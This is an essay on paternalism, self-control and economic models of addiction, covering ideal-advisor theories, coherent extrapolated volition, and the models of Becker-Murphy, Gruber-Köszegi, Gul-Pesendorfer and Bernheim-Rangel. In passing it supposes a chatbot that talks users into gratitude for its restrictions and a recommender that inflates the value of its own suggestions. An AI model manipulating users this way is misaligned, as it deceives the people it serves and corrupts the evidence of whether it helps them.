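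The drinker's advisor would know how the evening would go with and without the whisky, including how miserable she would be if the bartender refused. The advisor might agree with her noon request, or with her request at ten if a single drink with her sister would do her good and wouldn't lead to another. So ideal-advisor accounts don't favour calm or earlier preferences as such. The bartender can't consult the advisor, so he has to treat both requests as evidence of what the advisor would want for her.

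David Enoch questions why anyone who thinks desires make things good should look beyond a person's actual desires. In his analogy, people replace a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it, and they would have no such reason if the watch's reading settled what time it was. Sobel replies that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. For example, an ice-cream taster may cleanse her palate between flavours even though only her own liking determines which is her favourite.

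### Could such an advisor exist, and why listen to her?

Sobel defends the use of informed desires against Enoch, but his earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), rejects the idea that the preferences people would have if fully informed determine their well-being. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the essayist Gwern, reconstructs his argument as a series of alternatives. To compare two lives, the advisor must know what each is like. If she hasn't lived them, she may lack knowledge that only experience provides. If she lives them one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets each before starting the next, she may reach different verdicts at different times, with no way to tell which is right.

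Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity. A person normally needs to have a particular kind of character already to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference.

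Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, replies that she shows such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her objections don't apply to accounts that require only as much information as a person is capable of having. The philosopher Stephen Campbell, whose reply Gwern summarises, argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. These replies work best for small decisions. The drinker has spent many evenings with whisky and many without, so comparing two ways of spending tonight doesn't require an impossible advisor, though comparing her whole life as a convivial drinker with a whole life of abstinence might.

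Rosati's other objection concerns authority. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that she may not care about the things her advisor does. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but she may have none herself, and so may be unmoved by what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted.

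In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a version of this objection by counting a person's ideals of who to be as part of what motivates her. A drinker who hopes to become someone who doesn't need whisky therefore has a reason of her own to listen to a better-informed version of herself, whose wishes may otherwise seem to her like a stranger's.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

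*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned a similar idea into a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. It distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but frustrate his volition, which is to have the diamond. Under the proposal, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

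Yudkowsky needed a goal that a program could approximate, whereas ideal-advisor theorists were mainly trying to define a person's good. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he describes how an AI might start from a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions. The model would predict that someone who mistakes bleach for water will drink the bleach. If the AI corrected the false belief in the model and ran the model again, it would find that the person wanted water.

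Correcting for weakness of will is harder than correcting a false belief. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, asks what people would want if, among other things, they had better self-control. With better self-control, the drinker would presumably keep to her noon request. But this assumes that self-control should protect the noon request, which is the point in dispute. Somebody who thought she was too hard on herself at noon might imagine her with more spontaneity instead. Yudkowsky's original condition leaves the choice to her because it depends on what kind of person she wishes to be, though her answer may also differ between noon and ten.

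Yudkowsky's comment also covers cravings a person doesn't yet have. He predicts that if he became addicted to heroin he would think it a great idea, but he doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason for giving him heroin. On his view, we should judge the desires a person might acquire by her present values. A company therefore couldn't justify making its product addictive by pointing to how badly its users would later want it.

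### Acting well against one's own judgement

Siding with someone's judgement is a good policy only if the judgement is usually the better guide. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* to show that it sometimes isn't. Huck is travelling with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn him in. But when he meets men hunting runaway slaves, he lies to protect Jim, and then blames himself for being weak.

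Philosophers call this inverse akrasia, because Huck acts against his judgement and does the right thing. Arpaly thinks he deserves credit, since he is responding to Jim's humanity even though he leaves it out of his stated principles. She makes a similar point about a person's own interests with the example of Emily, who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and sad and eventually leaves. If the doctorate was wrong for her, and she was unhappy because of the things that made it wrong, leaving may have been more rational than following her judgement.

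One reply draws on Watson's point that upbringing can leave a person with attitudes that sound like values but aren't. For example, someone may feel that divorce is wicked while seeing no justification for staying in her marriage. Huck's conscience may be like that. But Huck might well state his principle calmly and sincerely, since nobody has taught him a better one, and then Watson's test would count it among his values. A more promising reply appeals to an ideal advisor. A Huck who fully understood what slavery meant for Jim might well want the actual Huck to protect Jim. On this view, a helper should defer to a person's judgement only to the extent that the person would still hold it if better informed.

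The drinker's request at noon could rest on shame she learned as a child, and her wish for company at ten could come from a loneliness she ignored when she made the request. The bartender can't rule this out just because she was calm at noon. But examples like Huck and Emily show only that a desire can be sounder than a judgement, not how often it is. If the drinker made her request after years of bad mornings, she had better evidence for it than Huck had for his principle.

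### Is there a true preference to recover?

Some economists try to correct for people's mistakes by asking what they would choose without errors such as inattention or poor self-control. In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification". They object that it treats a person as a rational inner agent with coherent preferences, enclosed in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. They find no psychological basis for believing in such an agent. A cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even if she reasons perfectly, she may want whichever catches her eye, so there may be no fact about which she truly prefers.

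Likewise, the drinker may have no hidden preference about whisky beneath what she says at noon and at ten. This is a serious problem for software designed to infer her true preference from her purchases, but less of one for the bartender, because she told him at noon what she wanted. He can honour that request without believing in an inner agent, though he needs a reason to honour it over the one she makes at ten.

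Economists can also identify some mistakes without assuming that people have coherent preferences about everything. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), describe someone who bets on coin flips. When a coin lands on the same side three times in a row, she gives up money to bet on the other side. If she cares only about the money, her bets show that she thinks the other side is "due", a common mistake about chance.

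Once an observer knows about this mistake, her other choices become easier to interpret. Suppose that after three heads she can have one of two gambles:

- four apples on heads, or four oranges on tails
- five oranges on heads, or five apples on tails

A person who expects a coin to land tails chooses the gamble with four pieces of fruit. Given what she expects, she must be accepting fewer pieces to get oranges. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that behaviour can reveal a preference even when a mistake prevents the person from satisfying it. The method works well here because everyone agrees on the odds of a coin toss, but there is no comparable standard for how much a person ought to enjoy whisky.

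### Choosing between earlier and later selves

Observing more of the drinker's choices wouldn't supply that standard. Kőszegi and Rabin show that any pattern of choices is compatible with many different conclusions about what makes people better off, because well-being can depend on which options were available as well as on what a person chose. Their example involves candy and an apple, but it applies equally to whisky and water. Let *u*(*x* | *M*) stand for how well off the drinker is when she chooses *x* from the set of options *M*, and suppose that:

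*u*(water | {water}) > *u*(whisky | {whisky, water}) > *u*(water | {whisky, water})

A customer who struggles to resist whisky is best off where the only drink is water. If whisky is available she drinks it, because resisting it would be more unpleasant. Another customer might drink it simply for enjoyment. The bartender might not be able to tell them apart even by asking each to choose between an ordinary pub and one without alcohol, because the first might choose the ordinary pub to avoid admitting that she can't resist. They would then make the same choices, even though removing the whisky would help only her.

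Economists therefore need the further assumption about value that Beshears and colleagues called for when people reverse their plans. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will*, argues that measurements of utility can't settle whether to favour a person's short-term or long-term self, because the choice is normative. He favours the long-term self. Using Richard Holton's distinction between intentions and desires, he argues that intentions show what people really want, and that acting on them supports autonomy and freedom. Many people would accept that premise, but records of the drinker's purchases couldn't confirm it because it is a claim about what matters in a life.

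People can also misjudge things when they are calm, so Ostapiuk's conclusion cannot rest on the idea that they see everything clearly then. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts whose cravings had been satisfied offered significantly less than addicts who were currently deprived, although all of them were choosing for the same familiar situation. The drinker at noon may similarly underestimate how hard the evening will be, even if she is right about the value of sobriety.

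### Help requested, endorsed later or imposed

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice, against her will, for her own good. If the bartender refuses the whisky simply because he thinks it is bad for the drinker, his justification needs something like these premises:

1. On reflection, she would prefer not to drink tonight.
2. That preference is a better guide to her good than what she wants now.
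3. Refusing her would do more good than harm, counting any distress or humiliation.
4. Her objection doesn't by itself make it wrong to refuse.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth, arguing that how she spends her evening is for her to decide. Better knowledge of her psychology can support the first and third premises, but not the fourth.

Her request at noon makes refusing her much easier to justify, because she told the bartender to ignore the objection she is now making. He can refuse on her authority, without claiming to know better than she does what is good for her. Ostapiuk discusses the classic example of Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without following them.

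The bartender still has to decide whether the customer can take back her request not to be served. If she wanted to stay sober for an early flight and the airline has just cancelled it, she has a reason to change her plan, and he should probably serve her. If she says only that she really wants a whisky, she is describing the desire she warned him about. Her request also covers only one night, so if she tells him at noon the next day that she no longer wants his help, he has no authority from her to continue.

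If she made no request, the bartender might refuse because he expects her to thank him in the morning. Ostapiuk describes how the economist Thomas Schelling tested this idea with the example of Captain Ahab, who begs his crew not to burn the stump of his lost leg. They hold him down and cauterise it, and he later seems glad to be alive. Schelling doubted that this settles the matter, because Ahab is no longer in pain when he gives thanks. The drinker's gratitude would likewise come from someone who no longer wants the whisky.

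Predicting how a person would feel after each outcome is more informative. Yudkowsky notes that Fred would regret choosing box A and be satisfied with box B. Similarly, the case for refusing the drinker whisky is stronger if she would regret drinking it and be content without it than if she would merely be grateful for the refusal. But sometimes no option passes this test. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Helpers can also cause people to approve of their help. If a company designed a chatbot that talked its users into being grateful for its restrictions, their gratitude would be weak evidence that the restrictions had helped them.

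Overriding the drinker's wish for whisky is hardest to justify when the drinker never asked for help, has listened to the bartender's reasons and still wants the drink. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a friend's considered disagreement "settles it", because people are too unreliable at working out what others would want and too eager to interfere. He recognises exceptions such as parents and children, and he thinks that different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, which could kill someone by granting their wish. But his reasons for restraint apply to any helper, human or artificial, that predicts people's wishes badly.

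Interference can also change how the helper regards the person being helped. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* describes an "objective attitude" in which people sometimes see others as people to manage, cure or train. Someone who takes this attitude completely can talk to a person but can only pretend to reason with her. A bartender who secretly waters down the drinker's whisky is managing her, even if she would have agreed with his aim, whereas he would still be reasoning with her if he asked why she had changed her mind.

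Helpers can still take possible mistakes seriously. Kőszegi and Rabin object to economists who won't study people's errors for fear that governments will use the findings to intervene, and they regard that refusal as a form of paternalism too. A helper can try to find out whether someone's drinking is a mistake without having to prevent it. If a bartender only suspects that a customer wants to drink less, and she isn't in danger, the bartender can serve her whisky that night and ask about her drinking at noon the next day.

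## Mathematical models of temptation and addiction

A helper who suspects that someone's smoking is a mistake needs some idea of what kind of mistake it might be. Since the 1980s, economists and neuroscientists have proposed competing answers in the form of mathematical models. Two models may both predict that a woman will smoke a cigarette on a given evening, while one implies that taking it away would help her and the other implies that it wouldn't.

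To compare the models, suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 6 units of pleasure now and causes her 10 units of harm in the next period, while abstaining is worth zero. If she gave both periods equal weight, the cigarette would be worth 6 − 10 = −4, and she would not smoke it. The models differ in how they explain why she might smoke it anyway.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that an addict looks ahead and follows a consistent plan based on stable preferences. She may still care very little about the future. Suppose she gives each period half the weight of the one before. If a cigarette today has a benefit of 6 and a harm that she weighs today at 5, its net value is 6 − 5 = +1. Seen from today, a cigarette tomorrow is worth half as much, 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. This is still positive,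 so she plans to smoke tomorrow, and when tomorrow comes she does.

Addiction enters the model through the habit stock, which changes from one period to the next as follows:

*S*(*t*+1) = (1 − *d*)*S*(*t*) + *C*(*t*)

Here *C*(*t*) is the amount she smokes in period *t*, and *d* is the share of the stock that fades each period. If *d* is one half and she smokes one cigarette per period, a stock that starts at zero rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If she stops, the stock halves every period.

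A larger stock of past smoking makes a smoker want the next cigarette more, which researchers call reinforcement. When the habit is harmful, a larger stock also makes a given amount of smoking less satisfying, which they call tolerance. A rational smoker allows for both effects and counts the full price of a cigarette as what the shop charges plus the value of the future harm.

As the stock grows, both the pull of smoking and its full price rise. Smoking now leads to more smoking later only if the pull rises faster. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

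(*r* + 2*d*) × *a* > *b*

where *r* is the rate at which she discounts the future, *a* is how much the stock adds to the value of another cigarette, and *b* is how steeply the harm increases as the stock grows. People who discount the future heavily are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical level of the stock. Smoking dwindles to nothing below that point and climbs to a high, stable rate above it. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke only a little, and why strong addictions end abruptly. The critical level also explains how brief stress can have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin during a war may come home with a stock above the critical level, although he would never have become addicted in peacetime.

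Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that many people become addicted because they are unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" if someone stopped them. On this view, a helper who confiscates the smoker's cigarette takes away something worth 1 to her. Information could still help, because if the true harm were 14 instead of 10, the cigarette would be worth 6 − 7 = −1, and she would stop once she knew. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that smoking per head had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers.

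The model also implies that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise, since a smaller habit will cost less to maintain. In 1994, Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy reported that cigarette sales fell in the year before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found this test weak. States had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year ahead, so smokers could rarely have known the next year's price. Sales are also a poor measure of smoking when people can stockpile cigarettes.

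Gruber and Köszegi studied smoking in the months after a state passed a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. They used American birth records, which cover about four million births a year and include whether the mother smoked and how much. Smoking among these mothers fell after the tax rise was announced, before the price went up. Mothers of newborns aren't typical smokers, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers ignore the future altogether. It doesn't show that smokers keep to their plans, because someone can consider the future and still change her mind when the time comes.

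### Present bias and habit

Now suppose the smoker is present-biased. She values a stream of outcomes *U* at

*U*(*t*) + β[δ*U*(*t*+1) + δ²*U*(*t*+2) + …]

with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Smoking today is worth 6 − 5 = +1, exactly as it was for the rational addict. But smoking tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, because both the pleasure and the harm now lie in the future. She smokes today and would like not to smoke tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the cigarette is again worth +1.

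This smoker would give up as much as 2 units today for a commitment that made tomorrow's cigarette unavailable, whereas the rational addict would give up nothing. She would even accept a ban that started immediately, provided it also covered tomorrow, because she would lose 1 unit by missing today's cigarette and gain 2 by avoiding tomorrow's.

Gruber and Köszegi use smokers' demand for self-control devices as indirect evidence of present bias. These devices make smoking less attractive, whereas quitting aids make not smoking less unpleasant. A rational addict might want a quitting aid such as a nicotine patch, but she has no reason to make smoking less attractive when she can simply choose not to smoke. Yet smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and smokers in one study tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

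Naive smokers don't ask for such devices, and Gruber and Köszegi report evidence that many young smokers are naive. In a survey of American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, expectations barely predicted who would quit, as 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who had expected to continue.

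*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) finds that awareness of future self-control problems can either reduce or increase overconsumption. A smoker who knows that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving has a reason to abstain. But if she is sure she will relapse tomorrow whatever she does, abstaining today may seem pointless.

Gruber and Köszegi combine present bias with Becker and Murphy's habit stock. Allcott and colleagues later used their phone experiment to estimate a model with the same two ingredients. Combining them gives a government a reason to tax cigarettes even if smoking harms only the smoker. In the worked example, any tax above 1 stops the smoker from buying. A tax of 5 would make her decide as if she counted the harm in full, since 6 − 5 − 5 = −4. This tax equals the harm she neglects, which in general is (1 − β) times the total.

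For real cigarettes, they value the life lost at $30.45 a packet. They assume a mild present bias, with β = 0.9 from one month to the next, so smokers neglect about $3 of that loss. The best tax is somewhat lower than $3, because a sophisticated smoker already cuts down to restrain her later selves. How much lower depends on how fast the habit fades and how strongly it drives smoking. They conclude that the tax should be at least about a dollar a packet higher than harm to other people would justify, at a time when the average American tax was 65 cents.

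This calculation measures the smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, with β set to 1. Gruber and Köszegi defend the choice by pointing out that she would use these preferences herself if she voted today on a tax starting tomorrow. They also show that a small tax would benefit her at every date, even by the preferences she has at that date. She loses very little by smoking slightly less now, and gains more because she will smoke less later.

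They could not show that smokers are present-biased. A present-biased smoker responds to an announced tax much as a rational addict does, and the data were too imprecise to detect the small differences.

They also doubt that markets will supply good commitment devices. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote to customers who had changed their minds. Similarly, a shop could let the smoker block cigarette orders for a week and then, at eight in the evening, offer to lift the block for a small fee.

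### The cost of resisting

A present-biased smoker gains from a restriction only if it changes what she does. But resisting a temptation can be unpleasant, as it is for the customer who struggles to refuse whisky. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models this discomfort. In the morning, the person in its example prefers a vegetarian lunch, but she knows she will crave a hamburger at noon. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant even if she could resist the hamburger elsewhere.

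They call the set of available options a menu. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* range over everything on the menu. The function *u* gives the value an option would have if it were the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Faced with the menu, she chooses whatever makes *u* + *v* largest. If she turns down the most tempting option, she pays a cost of self-control equal to the difference in *v* between that option and the one she chose.

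For the smoker, *u* of smoking is −4, the pleasure minus the harm. Let the temptation *v* be 3, and let both be zero for abstaining. Then *u* + *v* is −1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, so she abstains. But the value of the menu is 0 − 3 = −3. Removing the cigarettes raises that value to zero, so she is better off by 3 even though she wouldn't have smoked them.

A stronger temptation changes her choice. The table compares *v* = 3 with *v* = 5 and includes a tax that lowers *u* for smoking by 2 without changing the temptation.

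| Situation | Temptation of 3 | Temptation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes available | abstains, well-being 0 | abstains, well-being 0 |
| Cigarettes available | abstains, well-being −3 | smokes, well-being −4 |
| Cigarettes available and taxed | abstains, well-being −3 | abstains, well-being −5 |

In the right-hand column, the smoker abstains because of the tax but ends up worse off, since she avoids a loss of 4 from smoking but has to resist a temptation of 5. In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) prove more generally that, in their model, a policy that only raises the price of a drug always lowers the user's welfare, whereas one that makes the drug unavailable can raise it. They conclude that a fall in drug use doesn't show that a policy works. Similarly, if users close an app sooner because it has been made more annoying, that doesn't show that they are better off.

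*Harmful Addiction* also models habit by multiplying temptation by a factor that grows with past consumption. Suppose a single lapse raises the smoker's temptation from 3 to 5. She could resist with effort before the lapse, but now she gives in. Under some conditions, the model produces a cycle in which drug use climbs until the user checks into a clinic, then climbs again after she leaves. She consumes more just before entering the clinic because she knows she is about to go in. A helper who offers a smoker a week of strict limits starting on Monday might therefore see her smoke heavily over the weekend.

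Gul and Pesendorfer judge welfare by what a person chooses before temptation arises. If the smoker picks the menu without cigarettes on Friday, she is better off with it on Monday, even if she would smoke on Monday given the chance. They regard the Friday smoker and the Monday smoker as the same person. They imagine a man who gives a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit, and who offers what most people would find a poor excuse, that only the friend's earlier self wanted to stop.

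Their standard rules out restrictions that a person would refuse when calm. But someone may refuse a restriction that would help her, as the customer does when she chooses the ordinary pub because she won't admit weakness. Kőszegi and Rabin add that a person who wrongly expects temptation not to bother her would make the same choice. In simple settings, an observer can't tell the proud customer from the naive one.

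Opinion polls offer a rough test of the two views of taxation. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, smokers would vote against a cigarette tax, while in Gruber and Köszegi's they would vote for one. In a 2002 poll in Connecticut, 66 per cent of smokers opposed a 61-cent increase and 32 per cent supported it. This result counts somewhat against the idea that most smokers are sophisticated and present-biased. The poll doesn't show that the tax would make resisting harder, since contented smokers would also oppose it because they would have to pay it.

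The two models also differ on whether a limit can help someone who would never reach it. In the present-bias model, a cap of ten cigarettes a day does not help a smoker who would smoke only five anyway. In the temptation model it can, because she no longer has to resist smoking an eleventh. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, knew of no experiments on whether people pay to avoid temptations they would have resisted, so they pointed to savings instead. A present-biased saver who keeps some money within easy reach gains no commitment from locking up the rest, so she has no reason to accept a lower return on it. Yet many people keep some money in a house and some in a bank account. This is weak evidence for the temptation model, because people also buy houses to live in.

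### Planners and doers

An older model, published by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin in 1981, treats self-control as a conflict between a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about the present. The planner can work to change what the doer wants, for example by making the doer feel guilty. The planner can also impose a rule that limits the doer's choices, as a smoker does by keeping no cigarettes at home.

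Bénabou and Pycia show in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that Gul and Pesendorfer's menu formula, which describes a single person with stable preferences, can also describe a conflict between a planner and a doer that itself makes the person worse off. The smoker's choices would then be the same under either description.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) describes a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both kinds of self enjoy the present in the same way, but the short-run self cares only about the present. The long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers the person's utility by an amount that depends on how much immediate pleasure she gives up. If that loss is half the pleasure, abstaining lowers the smoker's utility by 0.5 × 6 = 3. Smoking would lower it by 4 overall, so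 she abstains, as she did in the menu model with a temptation of 3. If the loss were more than two thirds of the pleasure, she would smoke.

Fudenberg and Levine also allow the cost of self-control to rise more than proportionately with the temptation resisted, which the basic menu model does not. Resisting a cigarette and a drink on the same evening may then be harder in total than resisting them on separate evenings. Thaler and Shefrin's planner would suggest a standing rule. Fudenberg and Levine's model adds a reason to spread temptations out and to avoid asking someone for restraint when she is already using a lot of it.

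### Cues and mistakes

In all these models, the smoker does what is best for her by some standard she holds when she lights the cigarette. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, object that addicts sometimes describe what they are doing as a mistake while doing it. They also argue that rational addiction can't explain why a drinker would voluntarily take disulfiram, a medicine that causes a highly unpleasant physical reaction to alcohol.

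*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) builds a model on three premises: use among addicts is frequently a mistake, past use makes people sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. In the model, a person is in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode she considers all her options and their consequences, including the risk of entering the hot mode later. In the hot mode she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on her past use and the cues around her.

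Suppose the smoker weighs the future fully when cold, so that the cigarette is worth −4 to her. If she walks past the shop in the evening, she has a 25 per cent chance of entering the hot mode and smoking, compared with 5 per cent if she takes another route. Her expected loss is 1 on the first route and 0.2 on the second, so the detour is worthwhile if its inconvenience to her is less than 0.8. A message from the shop showing her favourite brand could raise the risk from 5 to 25 per cent without giving her any new information.

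In the hot mode she buys the cigarette at any price, so a tax of 2 increases her loss from 4 to 6. The tax may still discourage her in the cold mode, or stop someone else from starting. But Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, warn against policies that add to the financial burdens of people who are already addicted. They favour limits on advertising, help with avoiding cues, and "counter-cues" that direct attention to the consequences. They think prohibition may also have a role, but emphasise its harms, including black markets and imprisonment.

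They trace such mistakes to a fast mechanism in the brain that predicts short-term rewards. Slower reasoning can override this mechanism. As in Levy's account, addictive drugs act on it directly, so its predictions can be wrong.

Relapse fits this account well. Bernheim and Rangel point out that it often comes after the worst of withdrawal is over, when someone who only weighed costs against benefits would have less reason to use the drug again. Soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often after returning home than other young male addicts, plausibly because they had left the familiar cues behind. The soldiers may have differed from other addicts in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

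A mode in which nothing matters except the drug seems too extreme for many ordinary temptations. Levy's Nessa, who watches Netflix when she should be writing, would have stopped if someone had paid her to. Pennesi (2020), in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior*, replaces the switch with a sliding scale. A cue of strength θ gives the hot self a weight φ(θ) between 0 and 1, so the value of an option becomes

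(1 − φ) × (cold value) + φ × (hot value)

Suppose the smoker's cold self values the cigarette at −4, and her hot self, which counts only the pleasure, values it at 6. If φ is the weight on the hot self's value, the total is −4 + 10φ, so she smokes when φ is above 0.4. A large picture of a cigarette might raise φ past that point when a small one might not.

Pennesi leaves open which value counts as her welfare. An advertisement that makes the hot self stronger always harms her if only the cold self matters, but it may not if the combined value matters. At φ = 0.5 the cigarette has a combined value of +1, and a shop could claim that its advertisement had made her enjoy the evening more. The equation can't be used to check that claim. A system that raised the value of its own recommendations in this way would score well on combined value, which is a reason not to let its designers choose that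 standard themselves.

### Errors of learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how dopamine helps animals learn. The learner keeps an estimate of how good each situation or action is. After each experience, it calculates a prediction error, the difference between the outcome and its estimate, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome. As the estimate improves, the error shrinks to zero.

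In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish gave a formula for the idea behind Levy's account of judgement shift, that learning never makes a drug's dopamine surge go away. The drug adds an amount *D* to the error that learning can't cancel:

error = max(reward + value of what follows − current estimate + *D*, *D*)

The error can therefore never fall below *D*. For the smoker, the reward is 6 and the value of what follows is −10, so without the drug's effect her estimate would settle at −4. Suppose instead that *D* is 2 and that each experience moves the estimate by half the error. If the estimate starts at zero, the first error is the larger of −2 and 2, which is 2. The estimate rises to 1, then 2, then 3, and keeps rising with every cigarette, although each one leaves her worse off.

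Experimenters can test Redish's rule through an effect called blocking. Suppose an animal has learned that a tone predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the animal learns little about the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. But if the reward is a drug that always produces a positive error, as Redish's rule says, the animal should go on learning about the light. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this in 2007 with rats and cocaine. The rats learned little about the added signal, as they would have with an ordinary reward.

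That result counts against an error that never goes away, and it also weakens Levy's account. Drugs could still distort learning in a more limited way, for example by making the error larger at first. A video feed contains no chemical that raises dopamine directly, so it is doubtful that Redish's rule would apply to compulsive scrolling even if it were correct for cocaine.

Other learning models explain overuse without any drug. They combine a habitual system with a planning system, much like the habitual and deliberative systems that Haas describes. Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate social media users in this way. With *w* as the weight on planning, the value of an action is

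*w* × (planned value) + (1 − *w*) × (habitual value)

Suppose a smoker's planning system assigns a cigarette a value of −4, while her habitual system, which has learned only about the pleasure, assigns it 6. If the planning system has weight *w* and the habitual system has weight 1 − *w*, the total value is 6 − 10*w*, so she smokes when *w* is below 0.6. At *w* = 0.5, for example, the total is +1.

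The simulations also include a recommender that learns what its users accept. More users avoided addiction when they relied more on planning, but planning depends on an accurate picture of the world. When Bolis and colleagues hid the healthy state from the simulated users, so that they never learned they could reach it, many more became addicted. Similarly, a smoker who can't imagine an evening without cigarettes may plan carefully and still never consider quitting. She needs some experience of going without them, which more time to think won't give her.

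Bolis and colleagues count a simulated user as addicted if it fails to follow the policy that is best under the rewards they wrote into the program. This works in a simulation because the programmers decide what is good for the user. A learning rule describes how a smoker comes to value cigarettes, but it doesn't specify what is good for her, so anyone who applies it to real people has to decide that separately.

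The distinction between wanting and liking suggests a partial standard. Bernheim and Rangel describe evidence against the view, once held by neuroscientists, that dopamine measures pleasure. In one experiment they cite, by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, rats with impaired dopamine systems still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes. Berridge and Robinson concluded that drugs sensitise the brain systems that make a person want to take the drug, but not those that produce the pleasure of taking it. Many long-term users say that the high has faded and that they keep trying to recover it.

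Suppose years of smoking have reduced the smoker's pleasure from 6 to 2 without weakening her craving. Each cigarette now leaves her 8 worse off overall, but she buys as many as before. Since her purchases measure what she wants, a helper could learn more by asking how much she enjoyed each cigarette just after she finished it. Low ratings would suggest that she wants cigarettes more than she likes them. High ratings would not show that smoking was good for her, since she wouldn't yet have suffered the harm.

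### Telling the models apart

All these models can assign the evening cigarette a value of +1 at the moment of choice. The rational addict and the present-biased smoker both value it at +1, and so do the menu model with a temptation of 5, Pennesi's model with a hot weight of one half, and the learning model with planning and habit equally weighted. So we can't tell from her purchases at eight o'clock which model is right. Several could be right at once, since a present-biased smoker may also have strong habits and respond to cues.

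A tax helps the present-biased smoker but harms the tempted one, and a restriction imposed by someone else harms the rational addict. Offering a restriction that the smoker is free to decline is sensible under every model. The rational addict will decline it and lose nothing. The others may benefit, though naive smokers will benefit least, as long as they can't cancel the restriction the moment a craving begins.

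To find out more than the purchase shows, a helper has to look at what she chooses in advance, how she responds to cues, or how she feels afterwards.

| Model | Mechanism | Standard of welfare | Help it supports | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction (Becker and Murphy) | Past use raises the pull of present use, and she plans for this | Her own consistent plan | Accurate information and quitting aids, without restrictions | She turns down free restrictions on tomorrow's smoking and correctly predicts how much she will smoke |
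| Present bias with habit (Gruber and Köszegi) | Whatever comes now gets extra weight | Her long-run preferences | Commitment devices and taxes | She accepts a restriction for tomorrow alone but refuses one for today alone |
| Temptation and self-control (Gul and Pesendorfer) | Resisting is costly, and past use makes it costlier | What she chooses before temptation arises | Removing the option when she asks, without taxes | She pays to remove cigarettes that she would have left unsmoked |
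| Cue-triggered mistakes (Bernheim and Rangel) | Cues set off a mode in which she smokes regardless of her preferences | Her preferences in the cold mode | Avoiding cues, adding counter-cues and limiting advertising | Her smoking changes with the cues around her while prices and information stay the same |
| Learning and habit (Bolis and colleagues) | Habit or wanting outweighs planning or liking | None of its own | New routines and direct experience of the alternative | She keeps smoking after the pleasure has faded |

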